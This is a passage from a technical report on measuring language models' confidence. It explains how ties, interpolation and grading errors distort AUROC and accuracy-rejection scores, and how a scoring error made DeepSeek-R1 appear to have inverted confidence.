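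Sethi found an error of this kind in stored results from the 50 mathematics problems. Correcting it raised the AUROC of four-sample agreement from 0.870 to 0.919 and of eight-sample agreement from 0.926 to 0.945.

The effect is larger for accurate models whose samples nearly always agree. In another of Sethi's tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 56 of 60 mathematics problems right, and agreement among three further samples was below 100% on only two answers, both wrong. Sethi reports an AUROC of 0.750 with ties counted as half. Counting ties as losses would give 0.5, and counting them as wins would give 1.

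Code that ranks answers by their position after sorting gives tied answers different ranks based on their order in the file. If all answers have the same confidence, the AUROC can then be anything from 0 to 1, depending on where the wrong answers are in the file. Giving tied answers the average of their ranks avoids this and is equivalent to counting each tied pair of a correct and a wrong answer as half.

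### The invented end of the accuracy-rejection curve

Many papers plot selective accuracy against the share of answers rejected and report the area under this accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), where higher is better. By convention, accuracy is 1 at the end of the curve, where the system has rejected every answer and none are left to score.

The convention of setting accuracy to 1 at full rejection does little harm if the confidence values are all different, because the last real point is then very close to full rejection. With constant confidence, the system can only keep everything or reject everything, so the curve has just two points, the model's accuracy A at zero rejection and the conventional 1 at full rejection. The area under a straight line between them is (1 + A) / 2, which is 0.96 for a 92%-accurate model and 0.80 for a 60%-accurate one.

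Those areas suggest that accuracy rises steadily as the system rejects more answers, which cannot happen with this signal. Stepwise interpolation instead holds accuracy at its last value until the next available threshold. The areas are then 0.92 and 0.60, the same as the models' accuracies. Random confidence, the baseline that *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses, also gives these areas on average.

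The straight line therefore adds (1 − A) / 2 to the score of a signal that carries no information. A perfect ranking would have an area of about 0.997 for the 92%-accurate model and 0.907 for the 60%-accurate one. Constant confidence thus gets about half of the improvement from a perfect ranking for the 92%-accurate model, and about two-thirds for the 60%-accurate one.

On the ROC plot, by contrast, straight lines across tied groups are correct. Each axis shows a share of a fixed number of answers, so including more of a tied group at random moves the system along a straight line on average. The area under a curve with straight segments therefore equals the AUROC with ties counted as half. Steps would give constant confidence an AUROC of 0 if they went across first and 1 if they went up first, although Merdjanovska and colleagues describe stepwise interpolation as the default for AUROC as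 well.

The accuracy-rejection plot measures accuracy over the answers kept, so the denominator shrinks as the system rejects more. Randomly rejecting part of a tied group therefore moves the system along a curve, and within the most confident group it does not raise accuracy. Some researchers leave out the invented endpoint at zero coverage. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) measures the area starting from the coverage of a single answer and rescales the result to the width of the remaining range.

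### Two models on four classification tasks

Merdjanovska and colleagues measured how much interpolation matters in practice. They used Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, on four datasets:

- SST-2, the 872 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative.
- SST-5, 2,210 film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment.
- Yahoo! Answers, 6,000 question titles to sort into ten topics.
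- Amazon ESCI, 8,604 pairs of a search query and a product, with four levels of relevance.

They compared five kinds of confidence. The first was a single percentage stated by the model. For the second, they asked for the two best guesses with a percentage for each, and used the percentage of the better guess. The third and fourth both used four samples. One, which they call consistency sampling, measured how often the most common label appeared, and the other averaged the stated percentages. The fifth was the probability of the label's tokens, which was available only for Qwen3-32B. The table shows AUARC averaged over the four datasets.

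| Confidence signal | Qwen3-32B, straight lines | Qwen3-32B, stepwise | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, straight lines | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency sampling | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.814 | 0.703 |
| Stated percentage | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| Better of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.795 | 0.775 |
| Average of four percentages | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | – | – |

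Consistency sampling ranks first for both models when the points on the curve are joined by straight lines, but last for both when they are joined by steps. Four samples can produce only a few levels of agreement, so most answers share the top value, and the straight line from that point to an accuracy of 1 adds a lot of area. Token probability has almost no ties, and its score does not change.

The problem also occurs on other confidence scales and when the models reason before answering. When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked for confidence from 0 to 9 instead of a percentage, Qwen3-32B used seven values on SST-2, and straight-line interpolation still inflated the areas. With reasoning switched on, the five most common percentages still accounted for about 90% of both models' plain stated confidences. Both models date from 2025, so their scores may not carry over to newer models, but the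 interpolation error results from the ties and would affect any model that uses few confidence values.

The error probably affects other published results. Merdjanovska and colleagues inspected public code and found that several research groups had calculated AUARC with a general-purpose scikit-learn function that joins points with straight lines. Scikit-learn, a widely used software library, has no dedicated function for AUARC.

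Having few distinct confidence values also makes it harder to choose a threshold. On SST-2, rejecting 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's answers gives an accuracy of 97.9%. The next threshold rejects 39.7% and gives 98.7%. Anyone who needs at least 98% therefore has to reject about 140 more answers, even though the first threshold falls short by only 0.1 percentage points.

### Weighting digits by their probability

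The remedy that Merdjanovska and colleagues propose is to use more of the information in the stated percentage. When a model writes "95", it first computes a probability for every possible digit in each position. The method takes the average digit in each position, weighted by these probabilities:

confidence = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d)

Suppose the model writes "95" after giving the tens digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, and the units digit a 70% chance of being 5 and a 30% chance of being 0. Weighting each digit's value by its probability gives 88 for the tens and 3.5 for the units, so the confidence becomes 91.5%. Another answer for which the model wrote "95" will usually get a slightly different value.

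On SST-2, this increased the number of distinct confidence values from 8 to 630. The share of answers that Qwen3-32B had to reject to reach 98% accuracy fell from 39.7% to 28.1%. Over the four datasets, stepwise AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736. Averaging the percentages from four samples gave about the same AUARC (0.734) but used roughly four times as many tokens.

The method needs token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested it only on Qwen3-32B because the service they used for Claude did not provide these probabilities. The method also assumes that the model writes each digit as a separate token, and its formula does not cover a confidence of 100%.

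The formula also wrongly treats the two digits as independent. Suppose a model is evenly split between 89% and 90%. The average of the tens digits contributes 85. If the model writes 90, the formula adds 0 and gives 85%, but if it writes 89, the formula adds 9 and gives 94%. The true average is 89.5%. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept the approximation because an ordinary interface gives probabilities for the units digit only after the tens digit that the model actually wrote. They expect the error to be small because the tens digit contributes most of the value, but in cases like this it can reverse the order of two answers.

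### Randomized thresholds

Stepwise scoring assumes that a system must either keep all answers with the same confidence or reject them all. The system could instead keep a random subset of the tied answers, which would let it reach the coverage levels between those two options.

On SST-2, when Qwen3-32B rejects 205 answers, 14 of the 667 it keeps are wrong. When it rejects 345, 7 of the remaining 527 are wrong. The tied group between these two thresholds has 140 answers, of which 7 are wrong. Keeping a random 84% of that group would give an average accuracy of 98% while rejecting about 26% of all answers. This is slightly better than the 28.1% for digit weighting, and it needs no token probabilities. The difference is only about 18 answers, too few to show that random selection is better in general. But much of the benefit of digit weighting on this test may come from having more thresholds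 to choose from.

Random selection also has drawbacks. The 98% is an average over random draws, so a particular draw can fall short. Two people would get different treatment even though the system was equally confident in its answers to both, which may be hard to justify in medicine. A user could also keep asking until the system answered. These objections matter less for a large batch of documents where the only aim is to meet an overall error rate.

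Whether stepwise scoring is too strict therefore depends on whether random selection is acceptable. But stepwise scoring is clearly flawed as a measure of information, because adding random noise to tied confidences can improve the score. Suppose a model with 60% accuracy assigns 90% confidence to half its answers, 80% of which are correct, and 70% confidence to the other half, 40% of which are correct.

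| Signal | Stepwise | Average over ties | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant confidence, 60% accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Two confidence values, 60% accuracy | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Adding a tiny random number to each confidence would raise the second signal's stepwise area from 0.70 to about 0.74 on average. Its AUROC, with ties counted as half, would stay at about 0.71, because the noise carries no information. Joining the points with straight lines is worse, because here it gives the informative signal and the constant one the same area. Averaging over ties avoids both problems.

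Digit weighting raised AUARC by 0.023 compared with plain stated percentages, but raised AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670. Part of the AUARC improvement probably comes from having fewer ties, and the digit probabilities seem to add only a little information about which answers are right.

Merdjanovska and colleagues reject random tie-breaking because they say it approximates straight lines and so gives scores that are too optimistic. This is roughly true for tied groups lower in the ranking, but not for the most confident group, where random selection keeps accuracy flat while the straight line climbs to 1.

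The published averages are enough to roughly recalculate one of the rankings. For Qwen3-32B, random confidence has an area of 0.652, so average accuracy is about 65%. If the four datasets are treated as one, the two areas for consistency sampling, 0.808 and 0.683, fit a signal in which all four samples agree on about 80% of the questions. Nearly all of the difference between the two areas then comes from the straight line over that top group. Averaging over ties removes that line and gives an area of about 0.69. As long as stricter thresholds raise accuracy, the other signals have areas at least as large as their stepwise values, the lowest of which is 0.713. Consistency sampling therefore stays last, and a similar calculation gives the same result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AUROC also ranks it last for both models.

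The order of the other signals is still uncertain. With averaging over ties, the area for Qwen3-32B's stated percentages could be from 0.713 to 0.758, and the area for the better of two guesses could be from 0.731 to 0.757. Digit weighting has few ties and stays near 0.736, so either of the others could rank above it. By AUROC, the better of two guesses ranks first with 0.689, and digit weighting ranks third.

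Differences in accuracy also complicate the comparison, because the methods use different prompts, which can change the answers. Sinhal and colleagues found that their model's accuracy was 13 to 15 percentage points lower when they asked for probabilities for all nine tissue types and forbade commentary or a chosen answer than when they asked for the three most likely types. They therefore compare each signal with random confidence on the same answers. The same comparison for the four classification datasets, with averaging over ties, would require each answer's confidence and correctness.

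## Why discrimination is hard to measure in accurate models

Even with ties handled correctly, AUROC is hard to measure for an accurate model. There are few wrong answers to compare with the correct ones, so the estimate is imprecise. Graders also mark some correct answers wrong. These grading mistakes occur at much the same rate however accurate the model is, so they make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors. They usually pull the measured AUROC toward 0.5.

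### How precise an AUROC is

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave the usual formula for the standard error, which they wanted for planning studies of medical scans. With C correct answers, W wrong answers and a true AUROC of T, it is

SE² = [T(1 − T) + (C − 1)(Q₁ − T²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − T²)] / (C × W).

Q₁ is the probability that two random correct answers both have higher confidence than one random wrong answer. Q₂ is the probability that one random correct answer has higher confidence than two random wrong ones. The formula includes these terms because the pairs of correct and wrong answers are not independent. With 24 errors among 452 answers, there are 10,272 pairs, but each error is in 428 of them, so one unusual error affects a large part of the result.

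For an uninformative signal, T is 0.5 and both Q₁ and Q₂ are 1/3, which simplifies the formula to

SE² = (C + W + 1) / (12 × C × W).

In Cacioli's test of 20 models on 452 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 24 errors and DeepSeek-R1 made 6. With 24 errors, the AUROC of an uninformative signal has a standard error of 0.061 and a 95% interval of about 0.38 to 0.62. With 6 errors, the interval is about 0.27 to 0.73, so the same signal could easily score 0.3 or 0.7.

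Adding correct answers barely narrows the interval. With 24 errors and an unlimited number of correct answers, it would still be about ±0.12. One of Hanley and McNeil's examples had only 109 brain scans, but 51 were abnormal. For an uninformative reader, the formula gives ±0.11, which is slightly narrower than the interval for 452 answers with 24 errors.

Narrowing the confidence interval for AUROC to ±0.05 takes about 530 questions if the model is 60% accurate, 1,700 at 92%, 2,700 at 95% and 12,900 at 99%. Comparing two models takes more questions. Hanley and McNeil calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90 requires 176 cases of each kind per curve, which here means 176 correct answers and 176 errors per model. A 95%-accurate model makes 176 errors in about 3,500 questions. Because it also gives far more than 176 correct answers, fewer errors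 would be needed, but how many fewer depends on how the confidence values are spread.

The formula assumes few ties, so it doesn't suit a keep-or-withdraw signal. The AUROC of such a signal is (1 + J) / 2, and its standard error follows from the shares of correct and wrong answers kept, p and q:

SE = ½ √[p(1 − p) / C + q(1 − q) / W]

If a model keeps 97% of its answers, whether right or wrong, and makes 24 errors, this gives an AUROC interval of ±0.035 instead of ±0.12, because a nearly constant signal can't move the AUROC far from 0.5 in any sample. But ±0.035 is too narrow, because the model would withdraw fewer than one of the 24 errors on average, and the normal approximation is poor for such small counts. Cacioli used Newcombe's interval, which is more accurate for small counts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it puts J between −0.04 and 0.16, and therefore the AUROC between 0.48 and 0.58.

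When the true AUROC is well above 0.5, Q₁ and Q₂ depend on how confidence is distributed. Hanley and McNeil suggested approximating them by T / (2 − T) and 2T² / (1 + T), and found that other distributions gave similar standard errors. With very unequal groups, however, the approximation gives different intervals depending on whether the score is the model's confidence or its doubt, even though doubt only reverses the ranking. For a true AUROC of 0.85 with 24 errors among 452 answers, the interval is ±0.06 with confidence and ±0.10 with doubt. Hanley and McNeil also showed how to calculate Q₁ and Q₂ from the answers themselves, which avoids this problem. They warned that the sampling distribution becomes skewed toward 0.5 as the true value approaches 1, so a symmetric interval around an AUROC of 0.95 is misleading if there are few errors.

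### How many errors it takes to certify blanket confidence

To show that a model has blanket confidence, an evaluator has to estimate the share of errors the model keeps, and only the errors provide evidence about that share. Under Cacioli's rule, a model has blanket confidence only if it keeps at least 95% of its errors and the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for this share is above 90%.

The Wilson interval contains every true share s that is compatible with the observed share, in the sense that the two differ by no more than 1.96 standard errors. It calculates the standard error from s itself, as √[s(1 − s) / W]. This matters when the model keeps every error, because a standard error based on the observed share would be zero and the interval would have no width. With q now as the observed share, the lower end is above 90% if

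W > 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / (q − 0.9)².

If q is 100%, the right-hand side is 34.6, so the evaluator needs at least 35 errors. The number rises to 139 if q is 95%, because 95% is closer to 90% and harder to distinguish from it. The last two columns give the number of questions that would produce these error counts on average.

| Share of errors kept | Errors needed | Questions at 92% accuracy | Questions at 95% accuracy |
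|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35 | 438 | 700 |
| 97% | 71 | 888 | 1,420 |
| 96% | 97 | 1,213 | 1,940 |
| 95% | 139 | 1,738 | 2,780 |

A 95%-accurate model will make fewer than 35 errors on a 700-question test about half the time by chance. A 90% chance of at least 35 errors requires about 860 questions. The minimum of 35 holds only if the model withdraws none of its errors. If it withdraws one, the minimum rises to 53.

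Ten of the 20 models Cacioli tested made fewer than 35 errors, too few for any result to certify them. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers (95.8%), but the confidence interval runs from 80% to 99%. The model might therefore withdraw a fifth of its errors, which could make abstention worthwhile if it withdraws few correct answers, or only 1%, which would be too few.

Cacioli also simulated three of the signals from the earlier table of four cases, using 500 questions with either 40 or 150 errors:

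- The blanket signal, which keeps 97% of everything. The procedure rejected it in 30% of simulated tests with 40 errors and 91% with 150.
- The weak but useful signal, which keeps 90% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones. The procedure accepted it in 77% of tests with 40 errors and 99% with 150.
- The inverted signal, which keeps 85% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones. The procedure rejected it in 40% of tests with 40 errors and 92% with 150.

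The 30% for the blanket signal is the chance that the model keeps all 40 errors (0.97⁴⁰), since withdrawing even one would raise the number of errors required to 53. Most failures were inconclusive results rather than wrong verdicts. Verdicts on real data were similarly unstable. When Cacioli repeatedly drew random halves of the 452 questions, only 6 of the 20 models got their original verdict at least 90% of the time.

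### The effect of false errors on AUROC

Now suppose that a share w of the scored errors are really correct answers, and that their confidence is typical of the model's correct answers. AUROC compares a random scored-correct answer with a random scored error. With probability 1 − w the error is real, and the comparison has the true AUROC as its average score. With probability w both answers are correct, so neither is more likely to have the higher confidence, and the average score is 0.5. Therefore

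observed AUROC = (1 − w) × true AUROC + 0.5w.

In an invented example, 3% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and a model with a true AUROC of 0.85 answers 98% of the questions correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, it makes 20 real errors. About 29 of its 980 correct answers are on questions with a wrong key, so the grader marks them wrong. About 60% of the 49 scored errors are therefore correct answers, and the observed AUROC is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.64. The table repeats this calculation at other levels of accuracy.

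| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | False errors as a share of scored errors | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.9% | 7% | 0.83 |
| 92% | 89.2% | 26% | 0.76 |
| 98% | 95.1% | 60% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 96.0% | 75% | 0.59 |

The true AUROC is 0.85 in every row. Someone who tested these models in order of release would see measured AUROC fall steadily as accuracy improved, but only because the mix of real and false errors changed.

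These figures are calculated, not measured. They assume that wrong keys are equally common among questions the model can and can't answer, and that the model has its usual confidence on questions with wrong keys. If those questions are also ambiguous, its confidence may be lower, and the observed AUROC will fall less than the table suggests. The calculation also assumes that the grader never marks a wrong answer correct, but if 1% of the answers scored correct were really wrong, the 0.64 would fall by less than 0.01.

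The formula is a special case of a known result. If a share c of the scored-correct answers and a share w of the scored-wrong answers are truly correct, the AUROC's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by c − w. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) states an equivalent relation for training a classifier on two contaminated groups. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) gives the main condition, that contamination changes the proportions of the true classes in each group but not the distribution of cases within each class.

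A formula similar to the one above can mislead when applied to accurate models. To account for random grading mistakes, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language*, multiply the AUROC by 1 − 2p and add p, where p is the probability of reversing a grade. With 3% of grades reversed and a true AUROC of 0.85, this gives 0.83 at any accuracy. That is correct at 50% accuracy, where 3% of each scored group is misgraded. But at 98% accuracy, about 60% of the scored errors are misgraded, and counting the pairs gives an AUROC of 0.64. A more general formula in the same paper handles the two groups separately, and it agrees with that earlier formula if only the error group is contaminated.

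False errors, which are correct answers scored as wrong, also distort the test for blanket confidence, because the model keeps them as often as it keeps other correct answers. In the 98%-accurate example, suppose the model keeps 97% of its correct answers and only 60% of its real errors. It would appear to keep 82% of its errors. The counts of 35 to 139 should therefore include only real errors.

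### Grading mistakes that depend on confidence

Grading mistakes that are related to confidence can bias AUROC in either direction. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) distinguished these from unrelated mistakes, which they called noisy but unbiased. Unrelated mistakes leave the ranking of different signals on the same answers unbiased, since they shrink all the AUROCs toward 0.5 by the same factor. They do bias the AUROCs themselves, and the paper's authors acknowledged that scores could regress toward 0.5.

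The main example is answer length. A common confidence signal multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers get lower confidence. ROUGE-L, a common grading method, measures word overlap with a reference answer, and its usual version gives long answers lower scores even when they are correct. A long correct answer can therefore get low confidence and also be marked wrong, which makes the signal look better at detecting errors than it is.

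Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence signals with seven grading methods, using four models and four datasets. Answer length alone was a competitive signal when grading used word overlap or text similarity, but it ranked last when another language model judged the answers. Grades from the language-model judge also agreed best with human grades on 450 samples. This is good evidence that some of the earlier results came from the grading. Santilli and colleagues warned that a language-model judge can also share a bias with the signal, especially if the same model judges the answers and provides the confidence.

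Ielanskyi and colleagues showed how much a researcher can favour a signal by choosing the grading method. They took the average over several language-model judges as a reference, then looked for the grading method that most favoured each signal. The probability of the least likely token was among the top three signals in 12.5% of cases under the reference and 50% under the most favourable grading. They recommend calculating the AUROC for each of several judges and averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation reached 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it. Averaging does not remove mistakes that all the judges share, such as those a wrong answer key may cause.

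### What audits have found

Cacioli's test included 72 free-text questions, which a program graded by string matching. The program marked 168 answers wrong, but 83 of them were correct and just written in a different notation or form. For example, it rejected (1+√5)/2 where the key was "golden ratio". A stricter regrade found 73 such answers. By either count, close to half the answers marked wrong were correct, so the formula implies that AUROC's distance from 0.5 would shrink by nearly half. The models had kept 80 of the 83 answers, so those 80 looked like confident errors.

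The program also accepted some wrong answers, such as 2.7141 for 2.7183. Cacioli excluded these questions from the main analysis, along with the non-answers behind the withdrawn DeepSeek-R1 result. The other 452 questions offer two choices and have a fixed answer key, so notation should be less of a problem. But the released data don't include the models' responses to them, so nobody else can check the grading.

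Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a smaller scale in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions, graded the answers against lists of accepted names, and then checked every answer marked wrong. Four of the 14 answers marked wrong for DeepSeek and three of the 12 for Sonnet were correct. In one case, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight. They also removed one question, about the origin of French fries, because the answer is disputed.

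Regrading raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 90.9% and Sonnet's from 88% to 91.9%. It also substantially improved their apparent calibration, because a confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. After regrading, the AUROC of the stated percentages was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. Ignoring the disputed question, the formula implies an AUROC of about 0.83 for both models before regrading if the misgraded answers had ordinary confidence. Only nine errors remained for DeepSeek and eight for Sonnet, so even the corrected values are imprecise. Checking only the answers marked wrong can raise measured accuracy but never lower it, because it misses wrong answers that the grader accepted.

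Language-model judges, too, can wrongly mark claims as errors. In a second test, Meyer and colleagues had Sonnet 5 check 100 biographical claims by DeepSeek against Wikipedia. Sonnet judged that the article contradicted 20 of them. Manual inspection changed 15 of these to supported or undecidable, leaving only five errors for measuring discrimination.

Programming benchmarks use tests instead of answer keys, but tests can be wrong too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a 500-problem benchmark in which models fix faults in real software. OpenAI picked 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

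- In 35.5%, the tests required details of implementation that a correct solution didn't need. In one problem, they failed any solution that didn't define a function called get_annotation, a name that was missing from the problem description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages apply only to problems that a strong model often failed. The flawed ones number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. The 59.4% is also not a value of w, because a model's solution can be wrong even when the problem's test is bad. But the audit shows that flawed problems can make up most of the ones that a strong model keeps failing. OpenAI also found that the models it tested had seen some of the problems during training, which may have helped them pass tests they could not have passed from the description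 alone.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) revised samples from 15 popular benchmarks to make "platinum" versions, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. When they found an error, they corrected the key or removed the question. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures were due to bad questions or keys. The method misses any bad question on which all the models agree with the key, so its counts of bad questions are minimums.

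### Real errors with high confidence

Some of the remaining errors are real mistakes that a model makes with high confidence. An observed AUROC of 0.64 can come from a true value of 0.85 when 60% of the scored errors are actually correct answers, or from perfect grading of a model whose confidence is often just as high when it is wrong. The confidence values and grades are the same in both cases, so the only way to distinguish them is to check the answers that were graded as wrong.

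There is good evidence that such misconceptions exist. After regrading, Meyer and colleagues found that three further samples all repeated the original wrong answer on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. One of these answers gave the wrong origin for the ambulance. Agreement among samples had an AUROC of only 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. Bad grading can't easily explain these low values, because the models' stated percentages had a much higher AUROC on the same regraded answers.

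Vendrow and colleagues also found real failures on their cleaned benchmarks. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may not make this mistake.

Still, when a model is highly confident in an answer scored as wrong, that is a reason to suspect the answer key. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) combined the judgments of four language models on whether one text was consistent with another. Experts then reviewed the cases in which the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing the label or the models' judgment. They found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of the cases in each of four datasets. When the models' combined confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. In the remaining cases,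 the models were confidently wrong. Discarding all high-confidence errors would therefore remove many correct answers that were scored as wrong, but it would also hide the failures that matter most for abstention.

When models repeatedly get a question wrong, the question may be hard or its answer key may be wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied ImageNet photographs that people had relabelled from scratch. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Each time a stricter selection halved the number of images left, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. Of the images that every classifier got wrong, only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object and had no classifier name anything that was in the picture. The exact figures may not carry over to language models, but in both settings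 a wrong key produces the same repeated failures as a hard question.

Regrading is practical for accurate models because they have few scored errors. In the earlier example with 98% accuracy, someone would have to check 49 answers out of 1,000. The person checking should not see the model's confidence, because it could influence their decision in close cases. Also checking a sample of the answers scored as correct would show whether the grader accepts wrong ones.

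Removing the false errors also leaves fewer errors for estimating AUROC. In the same example, the 95% interval for an uninformative signal is ±0.08 with the 49 scored errors and ±0.13 with the 20 real ones. The false errors pull the estimate toward 0.5, so the narrower interval is no advantage. With correct grades, an interval of ±0.05 requires about 130 real errors, or more than 6,500 questions at 98% accuracy.

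## Twenty models asked to keep or withdraw their answers

Several of the error counts in the discussion of blanket confidence came from a battery of questions that Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher in Melbourne, published in April 2026. A model answers each question and then decides whether to keep or withdraw the answer. A scoring error in the results led to a much-cited claim that one model, DeepSeek-R1, had inverted confidence. Cacioli corrected the error in November 2026.

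### The battery

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, put 524 questions to each of 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. Every question started a new conversation, so earlier answers could not affect later ones. The questions are divided into six tracks, most modelled on psychology experiments.

| Track | Questions | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
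| Learning | 98 | Decide which of two objects shares a made-up name with a third |
| Metacognition | 90 | Judge whether a claim about the speed of light is true |
| Social cognition | 116 | Decide whether "some students passed" is technically true if all 30 did |
| Attention | 60 | Choose between two readings of an ambiguous passage |
| Executive function | 88 | Decide whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger |
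| Prospective regulation | 72 | Choose whether to attempt a question at all, then answer it |

After each answer, the model chooses KEEP or WITHDRAW, and then BET or NO_BET on whether the answer is correct. Each choice is a binary confidence signal. Together they give a four-level score, from KEEP and BET (highest) to WITHDRAW and NO_BET (lowest).

On the sixth track, unlike the other five, the model chooses before answering whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. A correct direct answer earns full credit, a correct answer with a hint earns half, and declining earns a quarter. Answers on this track are free text, while the other tracks, with 452 questions in total, offer two choices.

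### How DeepSeek-R1 came to look inverted

In April 2026, a companion paper reported an AUROC of 0.031 for DeepSeek-R1 on the four-level score, which would be almost perfect inversion. It also reported that R1's accuracy was 85.3% on all questions but only 11.3% on the 10% of answers with the highest confidence. The corrected version of the work, from November 2026, supersedes both results, and Cacioli no longer describes R1 as inverted.

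The error came from counting R1's abstentions as confident wrong answers. R1 declined to answer 71 of the 72 questions on the sixth track. The software logged each decline as KEEP with a bet, the highest confidence level, and scored it as wrong.

R1 scored 0.253 on that track, which is what 71 declines and one correct answer with a hint would produce. Cacioli had reported that R1 declined 98.6% of the questions there and had warned that its low score didn't reflect a lack of knowledge, but the later April analyses still counted the declines as answers that R1 had kept.

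In the April data, R1 had 447 correct answers and 77 wrong ones. It appeared to keep 95 answers, but only 24 of these were correct and the other 71 were declines. Removing the declines changes Youden's J from strongly negative to slightly positive.

- With the declines: J = 24/447 − 71/77 = −0.87
- Without them: J = 24/447 − 0/6 = +0.05

Only six real errors remain, and R1 withdrew all of them. A system that kept 24 of these 453 answers at random would also withdraw all six about 72% of the time, so R1's result isn't evidence of a useful signal.

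The percentages that Cacioli published in April are enough to reconstruct the counts at all four levels.

| Choices | Correct | Scored as wrong | Wrong, without the declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, BET | 6 | 71 | 0 |
| KEEP, NO_BET | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| WITHDRAW, BET | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| WITHDRAW, NO_BET | 257 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing every correct answer with every answer scored as wrong, and counting ties as half, gives an AUROC of 0.031. This matches the published value, so the reconstruction is probably right.

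There is a second mistake in *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026), which concluded that R1 had bet on every answer because its table showed R1 never choosing NO_BET. The table's cells add up to only 248 of the 524 responses. The other 276 must be answers without a bet, which the AUROC calculation seems to have included and the table left out. The table for Claude Haiku 4.5 has the same problem. It shows 355 responses, all kept, although Haiku kept about 414 answers and withdrew about 110.

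### R1's bets

Without the declines, the four-level score has an AUROC of 0.32. With only six errors, an uninformative signal could score that low by chance, but 0.32 is still lower than the 0.53 for KEEP and WITHDRAW alone. It is lower because R1 bet on five of its six errors but on only 172 of its 447 correct answers (38%).

If R1's bets had nothing to do with correctness, they would cover at least five of the six errors about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence of inversion, because with 20 models and two choices each, we would expect one or two results this unusual by chance, and nobody predicted this one in advance.

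R1 bet on 166 correct answers that it had just withdrawn, or 37% of all its correct answers. Cacioli found that no other model combined WITHDRAW with BET on more than 0.6% of the questions. R1's behavior needs an explanation because the two choices are supposed to measure much the same thing.

Cacioli suggested that R1's long reasoning before each answer raises enough doubts that the model withdraws on principle. This would explain the withdrawals but not the bets. R1 might instead have treated WITHDRAW as something other than an expression of doubt, but no one has tested how it interprets the prompt.

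### Ties in the April results

Apart from the declines, the 11.3% also depends on how ties were broken. Ten percent of 524 questions, rounded up, is 53. The highest confidence level contained 77 responses, six of them scored as correct, so the system had to choose 53 of the 77. The published figure equals 6/53, so all six correct answers were among those chosen. Averaging over ties would have given 6/77, or 7.8%.

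File order would explain this. The declines all belong to the last track, so if the file lists the tracks in order, the six correct answers come first. A random choice of 53 would also include all six about one time in ten, so their inclusion alone doesn't prove that file order is the cause. Without the declines, the highest level contains only those six correct answers.

File order may also explain an odd result for Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google. In April it had a selective-prediction gain of 12.6 percentage points despite an AUROC of 0.483, slightly worse than chance. Gemma scored 0.115 on the sixth track, less than half what it would have scored by declining everything, so most of its answers there must have been wrong. If the tie-breaking ranked earlier tracks first, keeping roughly the first half of the ranking would have left out nearly all of these errors.

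The size of the gain fits this explanation. Gemma kept 302 answers on the first five tracks, and 72.8% of them were correct. Its score on the sixth track implies an accuracy of 60% to 63% on all 524 questions. Keeping only those 302 answers would give a gain of 10 to 13 points, mostly from dropping a track on which the model did badly, since its gain on the first five tracks alone is 3.4 points.

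Both explanations are inferences from the published numbers. Confirming them would require the code that sorted the answers and the file's row order.

### A default value for GPT-oss-120B

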